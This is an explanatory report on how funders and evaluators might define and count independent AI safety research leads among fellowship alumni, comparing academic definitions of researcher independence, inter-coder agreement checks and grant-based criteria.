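# Deciding who counts as an independent AI safety research lead

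## Why programs are judged by the research leads they produce

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems pursue something their makers did not intend. The field is young, universities have rarely taught it, and many of its researchers came in through a fellowship, mentorship scheme or course that trained them for the work. By one 2026 tally, funders have put at least $70 million into these training programs, and they want to know which ones work. One common way to judge a program is to look for alumni who now lead their own research.

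An independent research lead is a researcher who chooses the problems, directs the work on them, and no longer relies on a former mentor (whoever supervised them during a training program or a doctorate) to do either. There is no agreed rule for deciding who qualifies, so two people could count the leads in the same list of alumni and get very different numbers.

### What a training program does

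MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the largest of the research fellowships. Its winter 2027 cohort gets 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. The autumn 2026 cohort, the first under a new schedule of three cohorts a year, gets 10 weeks and a stipend of $5,000 a month. Each fellow works with one or more mentors, who are established researchers at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Most fellows have their own project, which they typically scope with their mentor in the early weeks, according to *Applying to MATS*. MATS expects fellows to grow more independent during the program. Afterwards they can apply for a 6-to-12-month extension with further pay and mentorship, and more than 80% of those who apply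 get it.

Other programs have the same structure but differ in length and host. OpenAI, for instance, scheduled a pilot Safety Fellowship from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, with mentors from its own staff.

People enter these programs with very different levels of readiness to lead research. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that the median fellow is 27, about a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already hold a PhD. MATS also relies heavily on picking people who are nearly ready. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, its 2024 report on hiring by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, says that ten weeks are too few to build a researcher from scratch, so MATS prefers applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there".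 Some alumni who lead research today were probably close to doing so when they arrived.

MATS counts 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

### Why leads matter more than headcount

The argument for counting leads goes back at least to *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a memo Kidd (2023) wrote for discussion among people who build up the field. He divided researchers into leads and contributors. An extra contributor, he claimed, helps an existing team get through its experiments faster, while an extra lead makes it possible to start another line of research alongside the first. Kidd reasoned that if time is short and nobody knows which approach will work, the field should want many lines at once, and the supply of good leads limits how many it can pursue.

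He gave two main reasons why contributors could not fill the gap. First, contributors are easier to train or hire. An engineering bootcamp needs only machine learning tutors, who are plentiful, whereas future leads learn from alignment researchers, who are scarce. Second, the research offers little ground truth. In most sciences, a failed experiment helps a team decide whether to carry on, but much alignment research concerns dangers from AI systems that do not exist yet. Somebody therefore has to "own" a threat model (an account of how AI could cause harm) and a theory of change (an account of how the research would prevent it), and revise both when a new kind of AI system appears. Without such a person, a team can spend a year on a problem that no longer matters.

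Kidd's evidence was anecdotal. After a long hiring freeze, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, hired five people as soon as one particular researcher joined. Redwood Research shrank, in part because it could not find or train research managers. Both cases fit the claim, but they are only two, and Kidd runs a program meant to supply research leads.

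In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, organization leaders and funders. They first wanted to find out whether a lack of research leadership really was the main bottleneck. In a footnote, yams and colleagues called this claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim held mostly for mid-sized organizations, and even there skill with people often mattered more than deep insight. Smaller organizations had usually formed around a founder's vision and had plenty of ideas to work through.

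By late 2025 the situation had moved closer to Kidd's description. In the fourth quarter, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that senior people who can supervise others are scarce. Each can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, so organizations with money to hire still turn away promising juniors and take people who need almost no supervision and can set their own direction. Kidd gave a similar account a few weeks later. He told The Cognitive Revolution that fast-growing organizations are limited by the supply of hires who can soon become research leads, managers or principal investigators of new teams, and mentioned managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people under them.

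MATS notes that its 2025 interviews are a synthesis of impressions, and it chose whom to interview. Some large organizations had supervisors to spare but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. Still, the shortage of supervisors looks serious given how many people are entering the field. An estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research fellowships that year. It rests on one person's count, unpublished at the time, and may count some people twice, since fellows move between programs, as *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found in a dataset of more than 600 alumni. But its order of magnitude is enough to show the problem. If one senior researcher could properly supervise five juniors, a ratio chosen only for illustration, 2,000 graduates in junior research posts would need 400 supervisors, and the next year's graduates would need more.

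Judged by headcount, a program that adds 50 juniors to the queue for supervision gets ten times the credit of one that adds five people who can each take on juniors. But the second program increases the supply of supervision and direction. That is the best reason for judging programs by the leads they produce, rather than any prestige those leads bring.

Judging programs by the research leads they produce has limits. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that the field's worst shortage of people is not in research, and that programs built to select researchers leave too few candidates for advocacy and for running organizations. If so, a count of research leads measures how well a program supplies one scarce kind of person, but not how well it supplies the others.

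### Why graduation day is too early to tell

In the 2025 interviews, people also told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Two fellows may finish with good papers that look alike, even if one found the question and worked out how to attack it while the other got the question from a mentor, along with weekly corrections whenever the work drifted.

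Employers wanted to observe candidates for longer in realistic conditions, and they wanted mentors to write structured evaluations with a heading for independence. Some also asked for shorter trials of about four weeks, but these were meant to show quickly whether a candidate suited their own organization. An extension of 6 to 12 months gives more time to observe a fellow, but it doesn't fully show how independent they are, because the mentorship continues too. What a fellow does without the mentor can be seen only later. MATS says its most important results, including new research organizations, leading roles and field-defining research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program.

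### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Kidd's memo had two kinds of researcher. The 2024 interviews led yams and colleagues to three, and "lead" is not one of them.

A Connector starts new lines of research by linking theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments that people can run. Examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. An Iterator is a strong experimenter who learns quickly from each result and usually advances an existing research agenda, a stated set of problems and methods that can occupy several researchers for years. Ethan Perez is the central example, and Neel Nanda and Chris Olah are others. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is best at managing people and projects or communicating the work. The report treats these as rough types and notes that experienced people often fit more than one.

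In 2024 most organizations wanted Iterators, though those with roughly 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more. Hardly any wanted Connectors, because a small organization typically exists to pursue the ideas of the Connector who founded it and has little use for a second one.

The later interviews found that Iterators were still in demand, but a majority of the technical organizations told MATS that they expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over the daily work of running experiments. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, commented that AI companies now look for something closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator. Kidd drew a different conclusion from the same trend, telling The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type in a year or two. Both are forecasts, and MATS has not formally checked how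 its 2024 findings held up.

Of the three types, Connectors seem the most obvious research leads because they choose problems for a living, but they count only if they have research under way to direct. One of the 2024 interviewees complained of the many "idea guys" whose ideas are not very good. Limiting the term to Connectors would exclude Nanda and Olah, whom the podcast's host described as having more or less defined their field. Iterators also count once they pick their own problems and direct the work on them, which some start doing after enough experiments, though others never do.

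Amplifiers are hard to classify because an Amplifier may run a team of ten while someone else decides what the team should study. Someone concerned about the shortage of supervisors would count such a person as a research lead, and Kidd did mention managers and research leads together, but someone concerned about the need for new directions would not. The definition given above excludes such a person because it requires an independent research lead to choose the problems. As a result, a program that produces excellent research managers gets no credit for them, even though growing organizations said in 2024 that these were the people they needed most.

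### What programs publish instead

This is a problem mainly because the programs have not agreed on who counts as a research lead. A 2026 audit of 17 programs, including MATS, the engineering course ARENA, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, found that none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results. The audit covered only public documents, and Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, has studied MATS in detail without publishing the results.

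Fixing the measure in advance matters more for leads than for most outcomes, because "lead" can be defined in many ways. A program that looks at its alumni first can choose the definition that suits them, counting team heads if it has produced many team heads, or grant holders if it has produced many of those. The resulting number can be flattering even if the program didn't intend to mislead anyone.

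The programs mostly publish the share of their alumni who work in the field. MATS reports 75%, LASR Labs, a London research program, reports 90%, and the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy, reports 70% (58 of 83 people). BlueDot Impact says that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months but does not define the phrase. Even the clearer figures are not directly comparable, because MATS counts alumni who "are working" in the field, while LASR Labs counts those who "have gone on to work" in it, which can include people who have since left. All of these figures count a research engineer in a first job the same as the head of a laboratory.

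Some programs also report whether alumni have founded organizations, which is a closer measure of leadership. MATS says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. Its earlier alumni survey, however, mentioned founding only as one example in an open question about "other" impactful outcomes, which 16 people answered. Such a question is useful for collecting stories but gives a poor estimate of the founding rate, since a founder who skipped it looks the same as someone who founded nothing.

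Even counting the people in the field is hard. The contractor who tried to map the whole field for MATS in spring 2026 reports in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* that some names appeared at several organizations, so a careless total would count the same person several times. Counting research leads also requires judging who qualifies as one.

Anyone who wants to count research leads needs a criterion for who qualifies, and there are five serious options. Holding a grant as principal investigator, the person named on the grant as responsible for the research, shows that a funder trusted someone with a project. Founding or heading a team shows that other people work under that person's direction. Supervising junior researchers provides a service that people interviewed in 2025 found very scarce. Writing agenda-defining work, a paper or essay that sets out problems for years of research,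 is evidence about who chose the problems. Setting an agenda that others adopt is a stricter criterion, because people who neither wrote the agenda nor report to its author must take it up. An alumnus could meet any of the five while a former mentor still made the important choices, so each criterion also needs a test of independence from that mentor.

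## Writing a rule that two people would apply alike

An independent research lead has to lead research and not rely on a former mentor to do it. Some people meet only one of these conditions. A fellowship alumna who heads a team of four, for example, may hire people, assign the work and decide when a result is ready to publish, but still depend on her former mentor to tell her every few months which problem the team should take up next. Someone else from the same fellowship may have hardly spoken to his mentor in two years but run experiments that his manager at an AI company picks for him, so he is independent of the mentor without leading any research.

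A count of team heads would include her, and a count of people who publish without their old mentor might include him. Both would be false positives, because neither is an independent lead. To exclude them, an evaluator needs a counting rule, a criterion precise enough that two people with the same records would reach the same verdict about a person.

Even experienced people's impressions of who is a research lead can be biased. *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2019), which proposes an indicator of independence, cites research that found evaluators often considered women dependent on their supervisors and men independent, even when the men had stayed in their supervisors' lines of research.

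### Definitions already in use

In US biomedicine, researchers traditionally counted as independent once they had a tenure-track post and a first R01, the main National Institutes of Health grant for individual investigators. The US National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* (2005) rejected this standard as outdated. It defined an independent investigator as someone free to define the problem "and/or" to choose or develop the approach. Such a person may work alone, lead a group or contribute one kind of expertise to a consortium, and need not have separate funding.

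Because of that "and/or", two people could disagree about a researcher who gets the problem from someone else but can choose the method. That researcher is independent if either freedom is enough, but not if both are required. Van den Besselaar and Sandström write "and" when they restate the definition, and an independent research lead also has to choose both the problem and the method. The National Academies committee was somewhat inconsistent about money too. In its closing chapter, it wrote that independence means "not only independence of funding, but independence of thought", which suggests that an independent investigator has both.

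Freedom of thought is also hard to verify from records. The glossary of the National Academies' *The Next Generation of Biomedical and Behavioral Sciences Researchers* (2018) repeats the 2005 definition, but it also includes NIH's definition of an early-stage investigator: a principal investigator who finished training within the past 10 years and has not yet won a substantial independent NIH grant. An official can check both conditions using the date the person's training ended and a grants database.

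*Career transitions* (2025), an article that draws on workshops with about 120 early-career researchers, proposes an even wider definition. It would call people independent if they help generate scientific ideas "with freedom of thought" and design and conduct experiments to test them. Many postdocs on a professor's grant would probably qualify, and so would many AI safety fellows before finishing their program.

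The European Research Council (ERC), a large public funder, uses a more concrete test. Van den Besselaar and Sandström summarize it as one or a few publications without the former PhD supervisor, but the current wording is looser. The ERC asks applicants for a Starting Grant, who can be up to ten years past their PhD, for evidence of the "potential" for independence, "for example" one important publication as main author or one without the PhD supervisor (ERC, 2026). A main-author paper written with the supervisor would therefore count. Applicants for a Consolidator Grant, meant for people further along, should already have shown independence, but the ERC gives no example of what would show it. So an evaluator who used the one-paper test to decide whether alumni have become independent would be treating a sign of potential as proof of independence.

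The ERC can use loose wording because expert panels read the proposals and interview the finalists. An evaluator with a list of 600 alumni can rarely review each person this way.

The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, gradually turned a loose standard of independence into a countable one. It awards the title of docent, roughly equal to associate professor in the United States, and applicants must show independence. Under its 2014 instructions, quoted by van den Besselaar and Sandström, they could do so by, for example, pursuing their own consistent line of research after the dissertation or supervising a doctoral student or guest researcher. Under the 2020 rules (Karolinska Institutet, 2020), supervision and having one's own research profile were only two considerations among many, and applicants "normally" needed certain papers. Karolinska Institutet (2025) dropped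 the word "normally". Since November 2025, applicants have needed at least two papers as first or last author, including one as last author, all written after the doctorate and without any doctoral supervisor as co-author.

Two clerks could apply the new rule and agree almost every time. But a paper that continues the supervisor's research now counts as long as the supervisor is not a co-author, and a researcher with their own line of work doesn't qualify until they have a last-author paper.

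Other Swedish universities use different tests for the same title. Lund University (2024) accepts having been assistant supervisor to a doctoral student as a sign of independence. Stockholm University's *General guidelines* mention at least a year as main supervisor, and papers written without the applicant's doctoral or postdoctoral supervisors. Both universities also accept grants won as main applicant. But a grant is better evidence of leading than of independence, since the invented team head could win one to work on her mentor's next problem.

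The European Union has a scale for whole careers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 18 December 2023 on a European framework* (2023) sorts researchers into four profiles:

- R1 researchers work under supervision, up to the point of a PhD or equivalent experience.
- R2 researchers have a PhD or equivalent experience but are not yet very independent in pursuing research of their own, raising money for it or running a group.
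- R3 researchers are able to develop their own research independently, attract funding, and lead a group.
- R4 researchers have the recognition of their peers as leaders of their field.

R3 comes closest to an independent research lead. But somebody who develops her own research and has neither funding nor a group seems to fall between R2 and R3, unless R2 covers everyone who lacks any one of the three (her own research, funding or a group). "Able to" is also a problem, because two evaluators could easily disagree about whether someone who has never had a group could lead one. Job titles do not help much, because some appear at two levels. The Council of the European Union (2023) lists "junior researcher/scientist" as an example occupation under both R1 and R2, and the copy of the list from Iscte (2025), a university in Lisbon, has "principal investigator" under both R3 and R4.

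The table applies five of these definitions to another invented alumna. Since her PhD she has chosen her own research question and published two papers on it as first author, with new colleagues and without her supervisor. She has no grant and no staff.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 2005 | Independent | She chose the problem and the approach |
| ERC, Starting Grant | Has shown potential | One such paper is enough |
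| Karolinska 2014, quoted by van den Besselaar and Sandström | Independent | She has her own line of research, if two papers make one |
| Karolinska Institutet, 2025 | Not independent | She has no last-author paper |
| Council of the European Union, R3 | Unclear | Nobody has seen her attract funding or lead a group |

### What a rule has to fix

To turn one of these ideas into a counting rule, an evaluator has to specify the qualifying event, the threshold, whether the person must still meet it today, the observation window, what evidence to accept, and how to treat missing evidence.

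The qualifying event is what must have happened, such as an alumnus becoming head of a research team. It should leave a dated record, which "became independent" does not. The threshold sets how much is enough, such as whether the team needs two members or five, and whether its head must have run it for six months or only a day.

The rule should say whether the event must still hold today, because teams dissolve and their heads sometimes go back to working under someone else. Tõnismann, Lokhtina and colleagues (2026) argue in *The impact of institutional governance on researcher independence across career stages* that researchers negotiate independence within their institutions rather than steadily gaining it. Their article is conceptual, but if they are right, a person can lose independence as well as gain it, and a yes or no holds only for a particular date. An evaluator can still count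 leads, but should print the date next to the number.

The observation window is the time after a program within which an alumnus must meet the criterion. Without one, older programs have an advantage, since a 2022 graduate has had four years to build a team and a 2025 graduate has had about one. The ten years that NIH and the ERC allow would be far too long for a funder deciding on next year's budget. MATS expects its most important results after 6 to 18 months, but a team that starts in month 18 has no record yet. Whatever the length, every alumnus counted should have had the whole window, so the evaluator has to leave out the most recent cohorts.

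Specifying what counts as evidence takes the most writing. In its instructions, Karolinska Institutet (2025) asks applicants to mark the qualifying papers in their publication lists and, for at least two, to report what every co-author contributed. To settle borderline cases, it specifies that an accepted paper counts before it is published, a systematic review counts as original work, and a sole author counts as a last author. But the English version of the instructions refers to papers on which the applicant is "both first and last author", where the guidelines have "first- or last-author", so someone reading it literally could require two sole-authored papers.

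An evaluator of AI safety alumni would also have to decide whether preprints and forum posts count as papers, and who counts as a mentor. Van den Besselaar and Sandström looked at the CVs of ERC applicants and found that some papers listed as written without the supervisor had a co-supervisor as an author. It also matters who certifies that an applicant is independent. At Lund University, the professor in the relevant discipline does this, and that professor could be the applicant's former supervisor.

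Missing evidence can change the result more than any of this. Suppose an evaluator can trace 60 of 100 alumni and finds six leads among them. The share of leads is 6% if the other 40 count as "no" and 10% if the evaluator drops them. If all 40 were leads, it would be 46%, which is absurd as an estimate but consistent with the records. The 10% is probably too high, because people who head teams are easier to find online than people who don't.

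When a fact that the rule depends on is missing, an evaluator can sometimes use a proxy. *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?* (2022) says the main data problem in calculating independence on a large scale is identifying PhD supervisors, and suggests treating a researcher's dominant co-author during the PhD as the supervisor. Training programs know who mentored whom, but an outside evaluator may need a similar proxy.

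Here is an invented example of a complete rule. An alumnus counts if, within 24 months of the end of the program, they had directed the research of at least two other people for six months, and if they still do so on the day of the count. A staff page or a letter from the employer is enough evidence, but a letter from the former mentor is not. If the evaluator finds neither a staff page nor an employer's letter, the alumnus goes in a separate column headed "unknown".

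Two people could apply this rule in much the same way, but it tests only whether someone leads research, not whether they do so independently. A team head whose mentor picks her research problems would pass, so the rule still needs a clause about mentors.

### Checking that two people agree

Even a carefully written rule can leave room for disagreement. A useful precedent is the shared taxonomy of PhD graduates' careers that people from several universities and professional organizations created in 2017. Early users found some of its categories ambiguous, so *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes* (Stayart, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) measured how consistently different people assigned graduates to categories.

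Pickett, the director of Rescuing Biomedical Research, gave the example of a PhD on a science policy fellowship, who could count as someone in further training or as a postdoc. An AI safety fellow on a 12-month extension is similarly hard to classify. The usual remedy is to write the decision down. The University of California, San Francisco's *Career Outcomes Taxonomy Definitions* puts hospitals for US military veterans under government and explicitly excludes them from academia.

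To see whether a rule works, two coders can apply it separately to the same people. In this invented example, they judge 100 alumni.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 8 + 84 = 92 people, or 92%. That sounds excellent, but most of it comes from people who are obviously not leads, and two coders who said "no" to nearly everybody would agree most of the time without reading a single record. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula as

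κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder says "yes". Here each says "yes" to 12% of the alumni. If they handed out those verdicts at random, both would say "yes" to the same person with probability 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144, and both would say "no" with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.7888. Therefore

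κ = (0.92 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.1312 / 0.2112 ≈ 0.62.

The coders' agreement is 62% of the way from chance to perfect. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces two common scales, which label kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" or "good", with the warning that they are only a guide. "Good" seems generous for a list of leads, because only 8 of the 12 people one coder names are also on the other's list. Both coders would report 12 leads, so comparing only the totals would suggest complete agreement.

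The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* points out that kappa falls when "yes" and "no" become unbalanced, even if the percentage agreement stays the same. If the coders had agreed on 46 leads and 46 non-leads, with the same eight disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. A program with few leads will therefore tend to get a lower kappa than one with many, even if its coders are equally careful. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa lets readers see whether a low kappa comes from imbalance or from frequent disagreement.

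The eight disputed people are the most useful result of the exercise, because the coders can go through them together and find out where they had read the rule differently. Perhaps one counted interns as team members and the other didn't. They should then amend the rule and test it on alumni neither has judged, because they already know each other's answers on the first hundred.

### Why rare outcomes need strict rules

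Two coders can also agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if the rule counts everyone with "lead" in their job title. In an invented example, a program has 200 alumni, 10 of whom really are independent research leads, and a rule catches 80% of the leads and wrongly passes 5% of everyone else.

The rule identifies 8 of the 10 leads and misses the other two, who are false negatives. It also wrongly passes 5% of the 190 others, which is 9.5 people on average. The count is therefore 17.5 on average, and only 46% of the people in it (8 / 17.5) are leads. The share is this low because non-leads outnumber leads 19 to 1, so even a 5% error rate adds more people than the rule correctly identifies.

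The same rule would do little harm if the outcome were common. If 75% of the alumni met the criterion, the share MATS reports as working in the field, the rule would correctly pass 120 people and wrongly pass 2.5. When the outcome is rare, mistakes can make up most of the count, so the rule would count ten leads in a program that had 200 alumni and no leads.

An evaluator who knew both error rates could correct the total. The rule would pass 5% of 200 people, or 10, even if none were leads, so the evaluator subtracts 10 from the count. The evaluator then divides by 0.75, the difference between the 80% of leads and the 5% of non-leads that the rule passes: (17.5 − 10) / 0.75 = 10. But this correction is right only on average and doesn't show which names are wrong, and someone would first have to investigate a sample of alumni closely enough to learn the error rates.

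It is better to make fewer false positives in the first place. If a rule still caught 8 of the 10 leads, it would have to wrongly pass fewer than one of the other 190 people, an error rate below 0.5%, for nine in ten of the people it counted to be leads. One way to get near that is to require two kinds of evidence, such as that an alumnus heads a team and that the former mentor no longer chooses the team's problems. If each test had the error rates above and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would catch 6.4 leads on average and wrongly pass about 0.5 other people. About 93% of those counted would then be leads, though the count would be roughly 7 instead of 10. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because the mistakes are likely to be related. For example, a well-known mentor's backing can help someone get a team and also make them look more independent than they are.

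An evaluator who has time for interviews can avoid part of this trade-off. Because leads are rare, even the loose rule passes only about 18 of the 200 alumni, so the evaluator could interview each of them and one of their colleagues. The interviews could remove most of the false positives, but they would not recover the two leads the rule missed among the other 182.

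## Holding a grant as principal investigator

The simplest version of this criterion counts an alumnus as an independent research lead if a funder has awarded them a research grant as principal investigator. Of the five criteria, it is the easiest to check. A grant has a start date, so an evaluator can tell whether it falls inside the observation window. Many funders publish their awards, so two people can look up the same record without relying on alumni's memories. The people who approved the grant also read a research plan and usually had no stake in making the training program look successful.

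### What the title means

A university usually applies for and receives the grant money for its researchers' work, then puts someone in charge of the project. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in its *Definition of Terms*, defines a principal investigator as someone the applicant organization gives the authority and responsibility to direct the project. An organization can name several, each answerable for the whole project. The title therefore shows who is responsible for the research, but not whose idea it was. For example, a junior researcher can be principal investigator on a project that a former mentor outlined.

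US biomedicine has nevertheless long used the first R01 as a mark of independence. The grant was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years to the junior scientists studied in *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019). NIH also offered newcomers smaller grants for two decades, but in 1997 it decided to abolish them and encouraged new investigators to apply for R01s instead, according to its history of the policy. NIH still tracks the age at which researchers get their first R01 or equivalent grant as one of several indicators of independence, despite the National Research Council's objections. The median was 42 in fiscal year 2025, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026).

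NIH's *Early Stage Investigator (ESI) Policies* defines early-stage investigators as principal investigators who are within 10 years of their training and have no substantial NIH grant yet. The rules for losing this status are the useful part for a counting rule. Researchers lose it when they win a substantial grant, even as one of several principal investigators. NIH's *Will I lose ESI status if…* explains that they don't lose it by serving as a co-investigator or by directing a part of the project subcontracted to another organization. *Early-Stage Investigator Eligibility*, a page from NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), says they can also keep it if their institution puts them in charge of an existing grant they did not apply for.

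Many awards are too small or too close to training to end a researcher's status as a new investigator. NIH's *New and Early Stage Investigator Policies*, an older version of the rules, exempts small and exploratory grants, all fellowships and all career awards. In effect, NIH asks whether the researcher was the named principal investigator on a substantial grant won in competition.

Because of the 10-year limit, counting only early-stage investigators would have missed 40% of the people who won their first R01 or equivalent grant in fiscal 2025. According to NIH (2026), 1,144 of these newcomers were early-stage investigators and 761 were past the limit.

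### How the list of equivalent grants changes the count

"R01-equivalent" grants are those on NIH's list of grants it treats like an R01, and the list has grown. NIH's *Average Age of Principal Investigators* (2008) gives four entries, two of which were the abolished grants for newcomers. *Funding Outcomes Data FY17*, from the neurology institute (NINDS), adds the DP2, an award for new investigators with innovative projects, to the institute's list. The 2026 list has ten entries.

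The table applies all three lists to the same awards. The last column covers early-stage investigators at NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), based on the breakdown in NIGMS's *Application and Funding Trends in Fiscal Year 2021* (2022). The bottom row has the reported totals, and the other two rows are calculated from the reported breakdowns.

| List | Grants on the list | All NIH, first-time awardees, fiscal 2025 | NIGMS, early-stage awardees, fiscal 2021 |
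|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | R01, R37, R23, R29 | 1,291 | 38 |
| 2017 | The same, plus DP2 | 1,332 | 59 |
| 2026 | R01, R37, DP2, R35, R56, U01, RF1, DP1, DP5, RL1 | 1,735 | 293 |

Across NIH, the 2026 list gives about a third more first-time awardees than the 2008 list. The true difference is probably a little smaller, because someone who won a DP2 years ago and a first R01 in 2025 would be a newcomer under the old list but not under the new one. The wider 2026 list also makes researchers look younger when they become independent. Their mean age at the first grant is 43.1 with that list and would be about 44.0 if only the R01 and R37 counted.

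The difference is very large at NIGMS, where the old list would be misleading. In 2016 the institute introduced a more flexible grant, the R35, and by 2021 it was giving R35s to 234 of its 293 early-stage awardees. Some of them had also applied for an R01. An evaluator using the 2008 list would have reported a sharp drop in new independent researchers, when the institute had mostly changed the kind of grant it gave them. Anyone using a list of qualifying grants therefore has to update it as funders change what they offer and recount earlier cohorts with the new list.

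Even with one list, totals for the same year can differ. The 1,144 early-stage investigators and 761 other newcomers add up to 1,905, not 1,735. The lower figure most likely comes from statistics on age, which researchers don't have to report.

The count also depends on how much money is available. Between fiscal 2023 and 2025, the number of early-stage investigators who won these grants fell from 1,587 to 1,144, although the number of applicants rose from 5,325 to 6,065. NIH attributes the latest drop partly to a new requirement to fund more grants in full, which left money for fewer of them. The 28% fall is not good evidence that fewer young biologists were able to lead research. In AI safety, a cohort that graduates when funders are generous will likewise produce more grant holders than an equally good cohort that graduates when funding is tight, so programs should be compared over the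 same calendar years.

### Four ways to be paid for AI safety research

AI safety has no single grant equivalent to the R01, and a threshold that high would exclude almost everyone. The median first-time R01 winner in 2025 was 43 years old, while the median MATS fellow is 27. An evaluator has to look at what each award pays for, because people use the word "grant" for very different things.

The closest match to an R01 is a research grant that pays for a stated project and names the person who will direct it. A rule limited to such grants counts people at universities and nonprofits, along with independent researchers who work alone.

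A personal stipend covers someone's living costs while they study, change careers or try out research. NIH defines a stipend as support during training and does not consider it payment for services. MATS fellows' monthly payments are stipends of this kind, including during the extension. Most fellows who apply for the extension get it, so a rule that accepted any funding would let MATS make them "leads" just by granting it. A stipend for someone to spend six months on their own research question is harder to classify. The evaluator should go by the application, whatever the funding is called. If the application sets out a project that the applicant chose and will direct, the stipend is a small research grant.

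A grant to an organization may pay for salaries, rent and whatever research the staff decide to do, without naming an investigator. In that case, it is better to count the person named as directing the research in the application or the organization's public description. The organization's head may be a manager who leaves the science to a colleague, and counting nobody would miss that colleague.

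A salaried post at an AI company usually involves no grant. A team head there gets staff and computing from the employer's budget, so outsiders have no application to review or award to look up. A rule that requires a grant would exclude all the OpenAI managers Kidd described, even though they could all be leads.

### Working through the errors

A hypothetical program has 100 alumni, 12 of whom really are independent research leads. Four hold research grants, and one lives on a stipend while she pursues her own project. Two head nonprofits and direct their research, which is funded by grants made to the nonprofits. The other five head teams at AI companies.

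Some of the 88 others have funding too. Seventeen have received stipends to study or change careers. One holds a research grant for a project that his former mentor designed and still directs, and another heads a grant-funded nonprofit where someone who is not an alumnus directs the research.

| Who counts | People counted | Leads among them | Leads missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an award to them personally, including stipends | 23 | 5 | 7 |
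| Named investigators on research grants | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Named investigators, plus heads of grant-funded nonprofits | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Named investigators, plus people named as directing research under a grant to an organization | 7 | 6 | 6 |

With stipends included, the rule counts almost twice as many people as there are leads, yet it misses seven of the 12. Most of its errors are people who received money to learn. Excluding stipends removes 17 false positives but also removes one real lead, the woman working on her own project, whom an evaluator could add back after reading her application. The last version does best, with only one false positive, but it finds just half of the leads, and no wording of a grant rule would find the five who work at companies.

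For this reason, the evaluator should record alumni in jobs where nobody applies for grants as "not applicable" rather than "no". If 40 of the 100 alumni had such jobs, the last version would give 7 out of 60, or about 12%, instead of 7%. The higher figure describes only the alumni who could have applied, so the evaluator should report the 40 excluded alumni next to it.

Failing to win a grant is also weak evidence against people who did apply. Wang and colleagues compared junior scientists whose R01 applications, submitted between 1990 and 2005, fell just above or just below the funding line. The two groups had been indistinguishable beforehand on everything the researchers measured. Over the next ten years, the unsuccessful applicants who stayed active at NIH published about as many papers each as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in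 their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

Highly cited researchers aren't necessarily independent, and the comparison leaves out people who gave up. Wang and colleagues tested for this second problem and concluded that the departure of weaker researchers could not fully explain the difference. For a counting rule, it is enough that the unsuccessful applicants who stayed did no worse. A rule that counts only the winners would separate very similar researchers. A longer observation window would help, since the gap in NIH funding between the two groups had disappeared by the second five-year period.

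### What a funder's decision is evidence of

ERC panelists who were asked how to recognize independence named being principal investigator on a grant as one sign. But van den Besselaar and Sandström argue that if people win grants only because they already show signs of independence, success with grants should be treated as a separate quality. On this view, a grant reflects what reviewers thought of the applicant. If a paper written without the supervisor impressed the reviewers, an evaluator who counts both the paper and the grant uses the same evidence twice.

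Grant reviewers don't always reward independence. Van den Besselaar and Sandström cite the National Academies' finding that reviewers usually wanted preliminary results from new investigators, so most funded research continued the work applicants had done as postdocs in established laboratories. A grant can therefore go to someone because they have stayed close to a former mentor's work.

The reviewers' judgment seems to be evidence in itself, because they have read the plan and the applicant's record, and an evaluator with 600 names has usually read neither. How much weight it deserves depends on the review. NIH has outside experts assess the science and allows federal employees to make up no more than a quarter of a review group. A private funder may leave the decision to one staff member, who may know the applicant's mentor. A funder that also pays for the training program is not fully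 independent of it, because its grants to alumni may reflect the same confidence that led it to back the program.

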